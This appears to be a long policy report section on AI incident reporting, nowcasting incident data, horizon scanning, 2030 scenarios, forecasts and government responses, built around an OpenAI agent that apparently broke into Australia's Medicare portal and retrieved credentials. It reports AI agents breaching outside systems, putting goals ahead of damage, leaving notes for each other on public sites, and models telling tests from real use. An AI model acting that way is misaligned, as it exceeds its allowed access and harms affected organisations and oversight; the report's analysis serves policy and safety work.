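OpenAI waited four weeks to report the incident, and its first report was still wrong or incomplete on an important point, although the usual reason for delay is that an early report may be wrong. OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September said the company had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also said there was no evidence of this. Ten days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the company's response and, as quoted by The Business Times, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

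OpenAI may have learned this only after further investigation. But an email sent in mid-August could hardly have been much less accurate about credentials, and it could have let Services Australia close the flaw weeks sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

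There is still a good case for some checking, because false alarms take up officials' time. If the aim is only to limit the damage, a company should report a suspected incident at once when:

chance it is genuine × damage avoided by early notice > chance it is false × cost of a false alarm

Suppose early notice of a genuine breach avoids $100,000 of damage on average, and each false alarm costs an agency $5,000 in staff time. A report with only a 5% chance of being genuine is then still worth sending, because its expected benefit is $5,000 (5% of $100,000) and its expected cost is $4,750 (95% of $5,000).

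An automated search through billions of runs may produce much weaker leads. If it flags 10,000 runs and only 20 are genuine breaches, reporting all 10,000 would avoid $2 million of damage but cost agencies almost $50 million. If a day of checking cut the list to 200 without losing any of the 20, the remaining 180 false alarms would cost $900,000. That day would save agencies about $49 million, but another four weeks of checking would have to remove many more false alarms to justify the delay.

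By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had identified and documented the Medicare case. The chance that it was genuine was presumably far above 5% by then.

### Reporting in stages

A company can send a short warning first and the explanation later. For the Medicare breach, the reports could have looked like this:

- **Within a day:** an AI model appears to have run commands on this server on 19 June, using this flaw. Take the server offline, keep the logs and call this number.
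- **Within two weeks:** these are the files and credentials the model retrieved, and these other organisations may be affected.
- **When the investigation ends:** this is why the model did it, why nobody noticed, and what has changed.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows companies to submit an incomplete first report. This is sensible because the draft EU code quoted by Ezell and colleagues called for a root cause analysis, which may take weeks to produce.

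The first notice can be confidential. On 18 September an aide to the minister read in the news about OpenAI's targets for publishing misalignment cases and asked whether the breach would fall under them. The agency's head of information security later replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. A confidential warning lets officials close a flaw before attackers read about it, but it also lets both sides put off an embarrassing announcement. Setting a fixed publication date would limit such delays.

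OpenAI has since moved towards staged reporting. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and then send regular updates. Its disclosure framework still sets no fixed deadline for disclosing cases that affect outsiders, but according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible".

Staged reports can also cause confusion. "We found no evidence that the model accessed credentials" could mean that investigators checked every file or that they had barely started. A form with separate boxes for "checked and found nothing" and "not yet checked" would remove the ambiguity. Corrections have to reach everyone who received the first version, as well as any minister who was briefed from it. All reports on one incident need the same reference number, or an analyst may count them as separate incidents.

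### Why recent months look quiet

Delays also distort incident statistics. An event enters a news-based database only after a news outlet reports it, someone submits the report, and an editor adds it. The "Reporting Lag" page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) measures only the time from the incident to the publication of the first report about it.

That gap was about 97 days for the Medicare breach and 103 days for the takeover of the German wiki, which began on 24 May and became public on 4 September. A chart of incidents by month drawn at the end of August would have omitted both, however quickly the AIID's editors worked.

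*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving automated cars, and a median of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few very late reports can raise a mean without changing a median. The paper's fitted curve for the car incidents implies a median delay of about 17 days, with about 12% of incidents taking more than a year. The curve probably overstates the longest delays, since its mean would be well above the reported mean of 170 days. The paper is unclear about whether it measures the delay to the news report or to the database entry.

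Short delays are plausible for deepfakes, but the one-day figure may still be too low. When the AIID's editors have to use an article's date as the incident date, the recorded delay is zero, whatever the true delay was.

Changes in the AIID's annual totals give a rough idea of how many incidents are added late because of both gaps together. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gave 346 incidents for 2025, citing an analysis by the website Cybernews. The Stanford AI Index, as reported in April in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), gave 362. These totals are 48% and 55% higher than the 233 incidents for 2024. Late additions probably explain at least some of the difference between the two totals, though Cybernews and Stanford may have counted slightly differently. Our World in Data's *Global annual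 number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID keeps updating its figures for past years.

Analysts can correct for late reports by "nowcasting", which means estimating the current total from incomplete data. They first work out from older incidents what share of a month's total has usually arrived after one month, two months and so on. They then divide each recent count by that share. In this invented example, an analyst looks at three months of data at the end of October:

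| Month | Incidents recorded so far | Share usually recorded by this age | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| August | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| September | 50 | 50% | 100 |

The raw figures seem to show incidents falling by almost half, although nothing has changed.

Insurers and security researchers use this approach for cyberattacks. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) arranges data breaches in a grid, with a row for each month in which breaches happened and a column for each month of delay. The model estimates the empty cells at the end of the recent rows. (IBNR, or "incurred but not reported", is an insurance term for losses that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet.) The paper left out breaches that took more than a year to become public, so its estimates do not cover them.

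Sangari and Dallal (2022) note in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* that companies sometimes take five to ten years to report an incident, because they have not realised that an attack happened, cannot tell what the attackers took, or fear for their reputation. Small incidents may never be reported. Nowcasting cannot correct for those, because it uses only data on incidents that somebody eventually reported.

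The correction also fails if reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose a new law meant that 80% of incidents were on record after a month instead of 50%. Of September's 100 incidents, 80 would then be on record, and an analyst who still divided by 50% would estimate 160. The analyst would tell the minister that incidents had risen by 60%, when only the speed of reporting had changed.

### How quickly different decisions need information

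Emergency responders need information within hours, even if it is rough. If a clinic's prescription agent has started ordering ten times the correct dose, the clinic needs to switch it off before the next patient collects any tablets. The clinic can find out later whether the fault lay in the model or the database. Switching the agent off for an afternoon over a false alarm does much less harm than an overdose that causes a serious bleed.

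When an AI agent malfunctions at one clinic, other clinics using it need a warning within a day or so that identifies the faulty version. In Australia, three more government agencies needed a similarly prompt and specific warning, because OpenAI's review found activity affecting them as well as Services Australia. Investigators can take weeks to reach a conclusion, but they have to be told early enough to save the evidence. If an agency deleted its server logs after 60 days, a notice on day 83 would arrive too late for anyone to check the company's account against the logs.

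*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes reporting deadlines that depend on severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. But companies and officials often misjudge severity at first. Services Australia rated one incident "low", and nine days later the prime minister called it "obviously unacceptable". A better first deadline would depend on whether anyone can still prevent harm. An open flaw in a government server would then require a warning within a day, even if the intruder had taken nothing, while a company could take longer to report a harmful decision that nobody could reverse.

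Legislation takes months or years, so learning of one incident a few weeks late makes little difference. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and hearing about the Medicare breach in August instead of September would probably not have changed that date. An accurate account of the cause would help legislators more than earlier notice. If they believed the main failure was OpenAI's slow email, they might pass a reporting deadline and do nothing about the longer delay in detection.

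## Horizon scanning for risks and capabilities not yet seen in use

Incident reports describe what AI systems have already done. A health ministry deciding whether to build its services around AI agents also needs some idea of what those agents will be able to do in 2030. Horizon scanners look for early signs, such as an odd result in a research paper, and judge which deserve officials' attention.

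Officials often use "horizon scanning" and "foresight" interchangeably. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) treats scanning as only one part of foresight, which also includes exploring possible futures and working out what to do about them. A ministry that pays for a scan can therefore receive a long list of signals with no explanation of what they mean.

### From a question to a briefing

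Analysts first decide what to look for, how far ahead to look, and for whom. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* advises them to write clear guidelines for the people doing the searching. A health ministry might ask which new abilities of AI agents could change prescribing in clinics before 2030. Asking only "What is new in AI?" would produce more material than anyone could read, while asking only about prescription errors might miss a paper on agents that hide their mistakes.

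The scanners then collect signals, usually from research papers and company announcements. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* also suggests using patents, generative AI and crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the chance of an event. According to UN Global Pulse's *A Horizon Scan User Manual* (2023), a core team usually has 10–20 scanners, who need no previous experience, and more people join later to check and interpret the results.

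The next step is filtering. Duplicates and old news are easy to remove, but weak signals are harder to judge because an early sign of something important often looks much like a curiosity that will lead nowhere.

Experts judge the remaining signals, often with the Delphi method. Each expert scores them anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone the scores and the reasons for them, and the experts score again. Suppose five experts rate a paper in which AI agents leave notes for each other on a shared web page. They score its importance from 1 to 10, giving it 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, so the median is 3. The expert who chose 9 explains that agents with restricted internet access could do the same on any public site that accepts text. In the next round the scores are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, so the median rises to 6.

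Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor reconsider without embarrassment. But people may also move towards the majority view just because most others hold it. If the lone expert had given in, the signal would have dropped off the list, three months or three years before OpenAI's agents did something similar on a German wiki. A scan for rare risks should therefore keep some signals that experts strongly disagree about, even if the signals' median scores are low.

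Analysts can then work out how the surviving signals might combine. The OECD's method includes drawing "futures wheels" to trace the direct effects of a change and then the effects of those effects, and using cross-impact analysis to judge how one development would make another more or less likely. Analysts use the results to write scenarios, which are structured stories about different futures. Finally, they brief decision-makers in a paper or a workshop.

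Few governments follow these steps exactly. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by organisations ranging from single government units to international initiatives. Sixty-four openly available technology scans came from *Scan of scans*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI. The OECD found that practice varied widely and that early signals were hard to interpret. It called for robust standards and more international collaboration.

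Without common standards, governments can't easily combine their scans. If ten countries flag the same risk, they may have made ten separate observations or read the same paper. Overlapping incident databases have the same problem, but it is harder to spot in scans because they may not list the source of every signal.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a scan collects 1,000 signals, of which 20 will turn out to matter. The scanners flag 16 of those 20 (80%) and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980 (10%). Only 16 of their 114 flags, or 14%, are correct.

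That is still much better than picking signals at random, which would be right 2% of the time. But if an expert needs half a day to examine each flag, the 114 flags take 57 working days, most of them spent on signals that don't matter.

| Scan | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Important signals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| Catches every important signal | 20 | 98 | 17% | 0 |
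| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 10% | 16 | 10 | 62% | 4 |
| Adds an equally accurate, independent check of every flag | 13 | 10 | 57% | 7 |

Catching every important signal barely raises the share of flags that are correct, because unimportant signals outnumber important ones by 49 to one. Reducing the number of wrong flags raises it far more. A second check also raises it, but misses three more important signals. The second check would help less if both groups of experts tended to make the same mistakes.

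The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how serious a miss would be. A ministry might accept 98 false alarms to avoid missing a new way for AI agents to break into hospital computer systems, but not to avoid missing a new billing tool.

Real scanners do not know their own error rates, because it can take years to learn which signals mattered. They could later check some of the signals they rejected, but they would learn little from a small sample. In this example, four of the 886 rejected signals are important. A random sample of 100 would contain none of the four about 62% of the time, so the scanners would probably conclude that they had missed nothing.

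### Scanning with AI

The OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, according to *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025). Of those users, 69% used it to find or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning.

Saving time was the benefit they mentioned most often. Most used AI only for simpler research tasks, such as gathering and summarising material, where it sped up their work by about 10–15%. In the example above, that would save six to nine of the 57 days. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 10% to 1% would save 44 days, so an AI tool that judged signals better would be much more useful than one that summarised them faster.

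AI also makes it easy to collect more signals, which can make the experts' job harder. Suppose a tool gathers 10,000 signals instead of 1,000, and the number that matter rises from 20 to 30. With the same error rates, the scan would catch 24 important signals instead of 16. But it would flag 1,021 signals in total, and fewer than 3% of those flags would be right. One expert would need more than two years to read all the flagged signals.

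Many respondents worried that AI invents facts, gives biased results and works in ways they cannot inspect. They also found it weak at looking forward, because it draws on existing knowledge. This last concern is particularly important for horizon scanning because an LLM's training data includes thousands of articles about deepfakes but perhaps nothing about a type of risk that nobody has yet named, so the LLM may well rate the familiar risk higher. A government could test for this by giving a model old signals whose importance is now clear. The signals would have to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes.

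Only 53% of public sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Data security and confidentiality rules also limited how some officials could use it. The respondents came from three foresight networks, so they may be keener on new methods than most analysts. But AI has improved a lot since mid-2025, so the survey probably understates both how many horizon scanners now use it and how much it can help them.

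### Two British attempts to describe 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials, has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It prepared the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), quickly for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit but did not publish it until April 2025. The second, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), replaced it in June 2026.

The office consulted more than 70 experts on the first set. It started with 27 important uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get on. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 possible combinations. The office dropped those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted to help choose the final five.

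The 2026 edition uses much the same method but adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect of AI on jobs, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. The office also rewrote all the evidence and added a more hopeful scenario.

| 2026 scenario | What 2030 looks like | Closest scenario from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected | AI Disappoints |
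| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely available models nearly match the best and criminals exploit them | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | None |
| Transformation Economy | AI has similar abilities but replaces many workers, and most profits go abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task and pursues concealed goals | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge |

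The most pessimistic scenario has changed the most. In AI Disappoints, AI systems in 2030 still struggled with multi-step reasoning and high-quality video. In its replacement, Slow Burn, they write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

An official who compared only the scores in the two editions would get the direction of this shift wrong. The office says it lowered the capability score from 3 in the "Wild West" scenario to 1 in Open Frontier, although the AI in Open Frontier is far more capable. Each score is relative to the technology of its time, so a 1 in the new edition still means AI substantially better than in 2026.

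Several of the 2023 ideas can now be compared with events.

| Written in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| From 2025, authoritarian states sell capable, competitively priced AI around the world | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, and China now leads in models that anyone can download |
| Around 2030, evaluators doubt their results because a model may know it is being tested | This was already a recognised problem by early 2026 |
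| In the late 2020s, open-source developers create agents that hijack other people's data and computers to reach their goals | In mid-2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into outside systems during tests |
| An "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis | The largest technology firms more than doubled their investment between 2023 and 2025 |
| Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025 | No conflict cut off the supply that year |

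The agents are the most instructive case. In the 2023 scenario, agents put their assigned goal ahead of any damage they cause, which is a good description of a model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal to look for spending figures. But in the scenario the danger comes from open-source developers, while the big companies keep their mainstream products fairly safe. A department that used the scenario to decide where to look would have watched the wrong developers and expected trouble several years too late.

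### Judging scenarios that are not forecasts

The Government Office for Science's five scenarios differ from forecasts because they don't give the chance that something will happen by a certain date. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each one. A scenario has therefore not failed if ministers prevent one of the harms it describes.

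The AI bust, the chip shortage and a breakthrough that sped up AI progress belonged to different scenarios, and the office never expected all of them to happen. Counting how many of the 2023 events came true would therefore be unfair.

Without likelihoods, scenarios can't always show a minister whether a safeguard is worth paying for. Suppose a safeguard would cost £100 million and prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. It is worth buying if the chance of something like Take-Off is above 10%. Testing the safeguard against the five scenarios would show that it helps in only one, but would not show how likely that one is.

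A set of scenarios can still be faulted if something important has happened that none of the five allowed for, or if the stories are so similar that a department would make the same plans for all of them. The office reviewed its first set and concluded that the five uncertainties still captured the main questions about AI. That seems right, but the headings are so broad that almost any development in AI would fit under them.

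Scenarios should also help officials notice which future is developing. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six exercises that the office recommends, one of which asks what a department would have to measure to find this out. The new scenarios give only limited help with this. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, while the decisive jump in ability comes in 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A department that waited for these events would have a year or two left to react.

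The department could instead choose measures that give an earlier signal and write down thresholds in advance, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. For example, it might track how far freely available models lag behind the best ones. If the gap were under three months by the end of 2027, the Open Frontier scenario would deserve more attention. If it had grown to 18 months, as in Transformation Economy, the department would have more reason to worry about depending on two American companies.

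### Stories and evidence reviews

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, took a more imaginative approach in February 2026 with *Foresight on AI*, which presents four scenarios through short stories, comics and invented documents. One invented document is a park sign that warns hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear, because several people have been hurt after following its advice. Another is a letter from 2035 about an insurer that used faulty AI to set premiums.

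In one comic, 22 landlords have instantly rejected a woman with good credit and a good job. She doesn't know that her current landlord's software has marked her down because her brother visits at night to look after her son, and because a camera spotted toys by the door. The software shares this information with other landlords.

People cannot report an AI system they have never heard of, such as an unfair model used to refuse them a loan. A fictional scenario can make officials think about such a harm before anyone has evidence of it, but it cannot show how likely the harm is. Policy Horizons Canada states that its scenarios are neither forecasts nor policy guidance.

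The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, is closer to a medical evidence review. A large group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assessed the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. They found that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, which makes safety testing less reliable.

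The safety report also covers how AI may develop. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for AI progress, and the OECD says this work contributed to the report.

An official who wants to know whether a risk is real should start with the evidence review, because it supports its claims with studies that others can check. But a review depends on what researchers have already published, and it goes out of date quickly. For example, a report published in February 2026 could not cover the breaches by OpenAI's agents that summer.

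### Expert forecasts

Forecasters supply the dates and probabilities that scenarios leave out. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century.

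Leaders of AI laboratories sound far more confident. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. A month later, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a basic form of AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

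Part of this gap of roughly 20 years arises because the forecasts are about different things. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Legg's "minimal" version only has to do what people can typically do. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every relevant occupation, so slow progress in one occupation could delay it for years. If there were 100 such occupations, and AI had an independent 97% chance of passing the test in each by 2035, the chance of passing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The outcomes would not be independent, so the true figure would be higher, but requiring success in every occupation still makes the test much harder than requiring it in most.

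The words "assuming it happens this century" also affect what a median date means. If a forecaster gave a median date of 2050 on that assumption but saw a 20% chance that it would not happen this century, their overall probability of it happening by 2050 would be 40% rather than 50%.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. Laboratory leaders can see models that outsiders can't, which should make their forecasts better. They also raise money and recruit staff partly on the promise of rapid progress, which might make them too optimistic. The panel has less at stake, but its members answered before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs and might give earlier dates today.

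A government can plan for advanced AI without deciding whose median forecast is right. If it needs five years to prepare for AI that can do most office work, the useful number is the chance that such AI arrives within five years. A panel whose median forecast is 2050 could still put that chance at 10%, which would be enough to justify a good deal of preparation.

Governments could also ask for forecasts that they can check soon. Legg's forecast will be testable in January 2028, if people can agree on what counts as minimal AGI, but nobody can check a median forecast of 2050 for decades. Governments would learn much sooner whose judgement to trust by asking about the next six or 12 months, for example whether an agent will complete a certain task.

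### What outsiders can learn about capabilities

Researchers outside AI laboratories mostly learn what systems can do from papers, benchmarks and estimates of computing power. Papers can explain how a system works, but companies choose what to publish and when. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, produce scores that outsiders can track over time.

One of the best-known measures of AI capability, from METR, is the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. The Government Office for Science reports that this rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months.

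At that pace, AI would manage tasks that take a person a month of work (about 160 hours) by early 2027. Yet Augmented Growth, the middle scenario, is meant to show current trends continuing and describes AI doing tasks of a month or longer in 2030. The office defends its caution by arguing that METR measures structured software tasks, at partial reliability, and that other work is messier. This is a good reason not to expect AI to handle messier work, such as running a hospital, by 2027. For software, though, AI may reach the scenario's 2030 level next year.

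#### Estimating training compute

Some outsiders also estimate how much computing a company used to train a model. A simple version of the calculation is:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it trains a model at 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, or about 5 × 10²⁵ over 30 days. Satellite images and electricity records may help an outsider estimate the number of chips, but not how long the company used them to train one model rather than to run experiments or serve customers.

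Such estimates can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Companies have reasons to prefer low figures, because some laws apply only above a compute threshold, but Anthropic knows the true numbers and outsiders have to guess them.

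If the estimates were too high, outsiders overestimated the computing power needed to train a leading model. They would then underestimate how many other companies and countries could build one. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A government that watched only for enormous training runs would miss a growing number of capable models.

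#### Models that nobody outside can test

Public benchmarks mostly cover models that outsiders can use, and companies' best models may not be among them. The clearest evidence of this in 2026 came from mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The three papers OpenAI withdrew the next day shared a sign error.

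Anthropic also had such a model. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), which used a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a startup used a non-public Anthropic model in November to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory.

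These results show the minimum that the hidden models can do, much as one documented incident proves that a type of harm is possible. They are weaker evidence of how often the models succeed, because companies seldom publish failures. The October release is a partial exception. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, put the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, which means the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, mostly from a single prompt.

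The proofs also show how quickly a scenario can become outdated. In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published its scenarios for AI in 2030. In both of the slow scenarios, AI is still poor at producing new insights, and it far outperforms experts in mathematics only in the faster ones. By November, AI had already gone beyond the slow scenarios in mathematics.

Scanning papers and benchmarks would not have revealed the hacking ability of the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal. A government that wants to know about such abilities before they cause an incident has to test unreleased models itself or obtain the companies' test results.

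## How governments check signals and act on them

A test result, an incident report or an alarming social media post gives a government reason to look further, but seldom enough evidence for a decision. Officials first have to sort the urgent signals from the rest (triage) and find a second, independent source (corroboration). They can then investigate or test to find the cause, choose a measure, and later check whether it worked.

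### One signal from start to finish

Suppose a government's AI safety institute received 20 public reports in March of coding agents deleting users' data, and 200 in April.

**Triage.** Half of the 200 reports are repeats, mostly of one viral story, and the other 100 describe separate events, so the rise is fivefold. The institute would drop the signal at this point if nearly all the reports described one event, or if it had added new search terms in April. The signal would be stronger if unconnected users named the same product and version. If a faulty version might still be deleting files, the institute should phone the developer that day and finish checking afterwards.

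A government can corroborate posts about AI agents deleting files by asking a company that sells backups, whose logs record which program deleted a file whether or not the customer complained in public. More posts would not be independent evidence, because the same viral story may have prompted them. Suppose the company's customers restored data after a deletion by an agent 1,000 times in March and 3,000 times in April, while the number of tasks given to agents doubled. Deletions per task would then have risen by half. If restores had only doubled, agents would be no more likely to delete data on a given task than before.

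| What contributed to the tenfold rise | Factor |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports | × 2 |
| Users more likely to report a deletion | × 1.67 |
| More use of coding agents | × 2 |
| More deletions per task | × 1.5 |

**Investigation.** All the agents may have become slightly worse, or one of them may have become much worse. If an agent with a quarter of the market had become three times as destructive, the average would also have risen by half (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5). The backup logs point to an agent whose developer released an update on 2 April.

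The institute runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 tasks, using copies of real systems. The old version deletes something it should have kept in 10 tasks, and the new one in 30. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. With only 1,000 tasks, the counts would probably be about one and three, which would prove very little. Engineers then find that the new version treats unfamiliar folders as temporary files. When they remove that rule, the count falls back to about 10. If both versions had done equally badly, the update would no longer be the most likely cause, unless the test tasks differed too much from customers' work.

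**Decision.** If the agent carries out a million tasks a month, the fault causes about 2,000 extra deletions. At $500 each, they cost users $1 million a month. Returning to the old version would cost users perhaps $200,000 in lost features, so the institute asks the developer to withdraw the update. If the old version had a serious security flaw, a warning and a quick repair would be safer than withdrawal. The evidence so far does not justify a new law on coding agents in general.

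To check whether the withdrawal worked, the institute can compare file restores per task for this agent with those for its competitors. If it worked, the agent's rate should fall by about two-thirds and the competitors' rate should hardly change. If both fell equally, the cause was probably something else, such as a change in how the backup company logs deletions. Counting posts about deleted files is a less reliable check, because they will probably become rarer within weeks whatever the institute does, as people lose interest.

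Governments are still working out how to do this. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists how to triage reports among the choices California has yet to make about its reporting law, SB 53. In the EU, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine them. An official trying to corroborate a report might not know that another office already has the evidence.

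### Australia's change of course

Australia had mostly turned down advice to regulate AI separately before an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. A Senate committee recommended an AI law in late 2024 after an eight-month inquiry, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The government did not table its formal response until 1 April 2026. In the meantime, it dropped a plan for ten mandatory guardrails on AI. Region (2026) reported that the government had also spent almost $200,000 looking for experts to join an advisory body, which it scrapped a few months after announcing it.

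Ministers defended this approach well into 2026. In May, Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton said Australia had no single AI regulator because AI would be embedded in "every single part of our economy", as quoted in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). In July he still wanted every relevant agency to pursue AI safety under existing laws, strengthened where necessary, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). The legal scholar Henry Fraser listed five safety priorities that ministers announced in mid-2026, which included privacy reform and workplace safety but not incident reporting by AI developers.

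The public learned of the Medicare breach on 24 September. On 10 November, 47 days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He said they included mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new AI safety regulator will oversee security controls, evaluate models independently and be able to impose significant penalties.

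According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies would have a fixed time to report, and those that reported promptly could expect some protection from penalties. Officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The review also covered the government's own failings. Agencies will get clearer rules on when to escalate an incident, and should disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet.

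A government can accept a recommendation without adopting the measure. The review apparently asked the government only to consider a mandatory reporting scheme, according to a Guardian report summarised in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. Albanese promised one, but the bill is not due until 2027 and it was still unclear how long the deadline would be. The government announced its response before releasing the full review, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported the response.

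OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to fight the reporting duty. Reuters reported that in October both companies told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notifying anyone was then voluntary.

### California's order and recommendations

California already had a reporting law, but its definition of a critical safety incident probably left out the Hugging Face breach. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists the events that prompted it, including AI agents hacking other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products.

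Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess four ideas:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers
- having such organisations verify the safety documents that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that developers had recently reported

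In an announcement reproduced in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Newsom's office named the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover.

The agency worked on the recommendations with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, and Newsom released them on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. OpenAI had certainly recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, and if a 48-hour deadline had run from that date, Australia would have heard 27 days earlier. A shorter deadline need not make the final account worse, because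 the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack already lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

The state could also order a developer to halt a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, the emergency services office would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Few of the other proposals include a follow-up review like this.

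None of this is binding without legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

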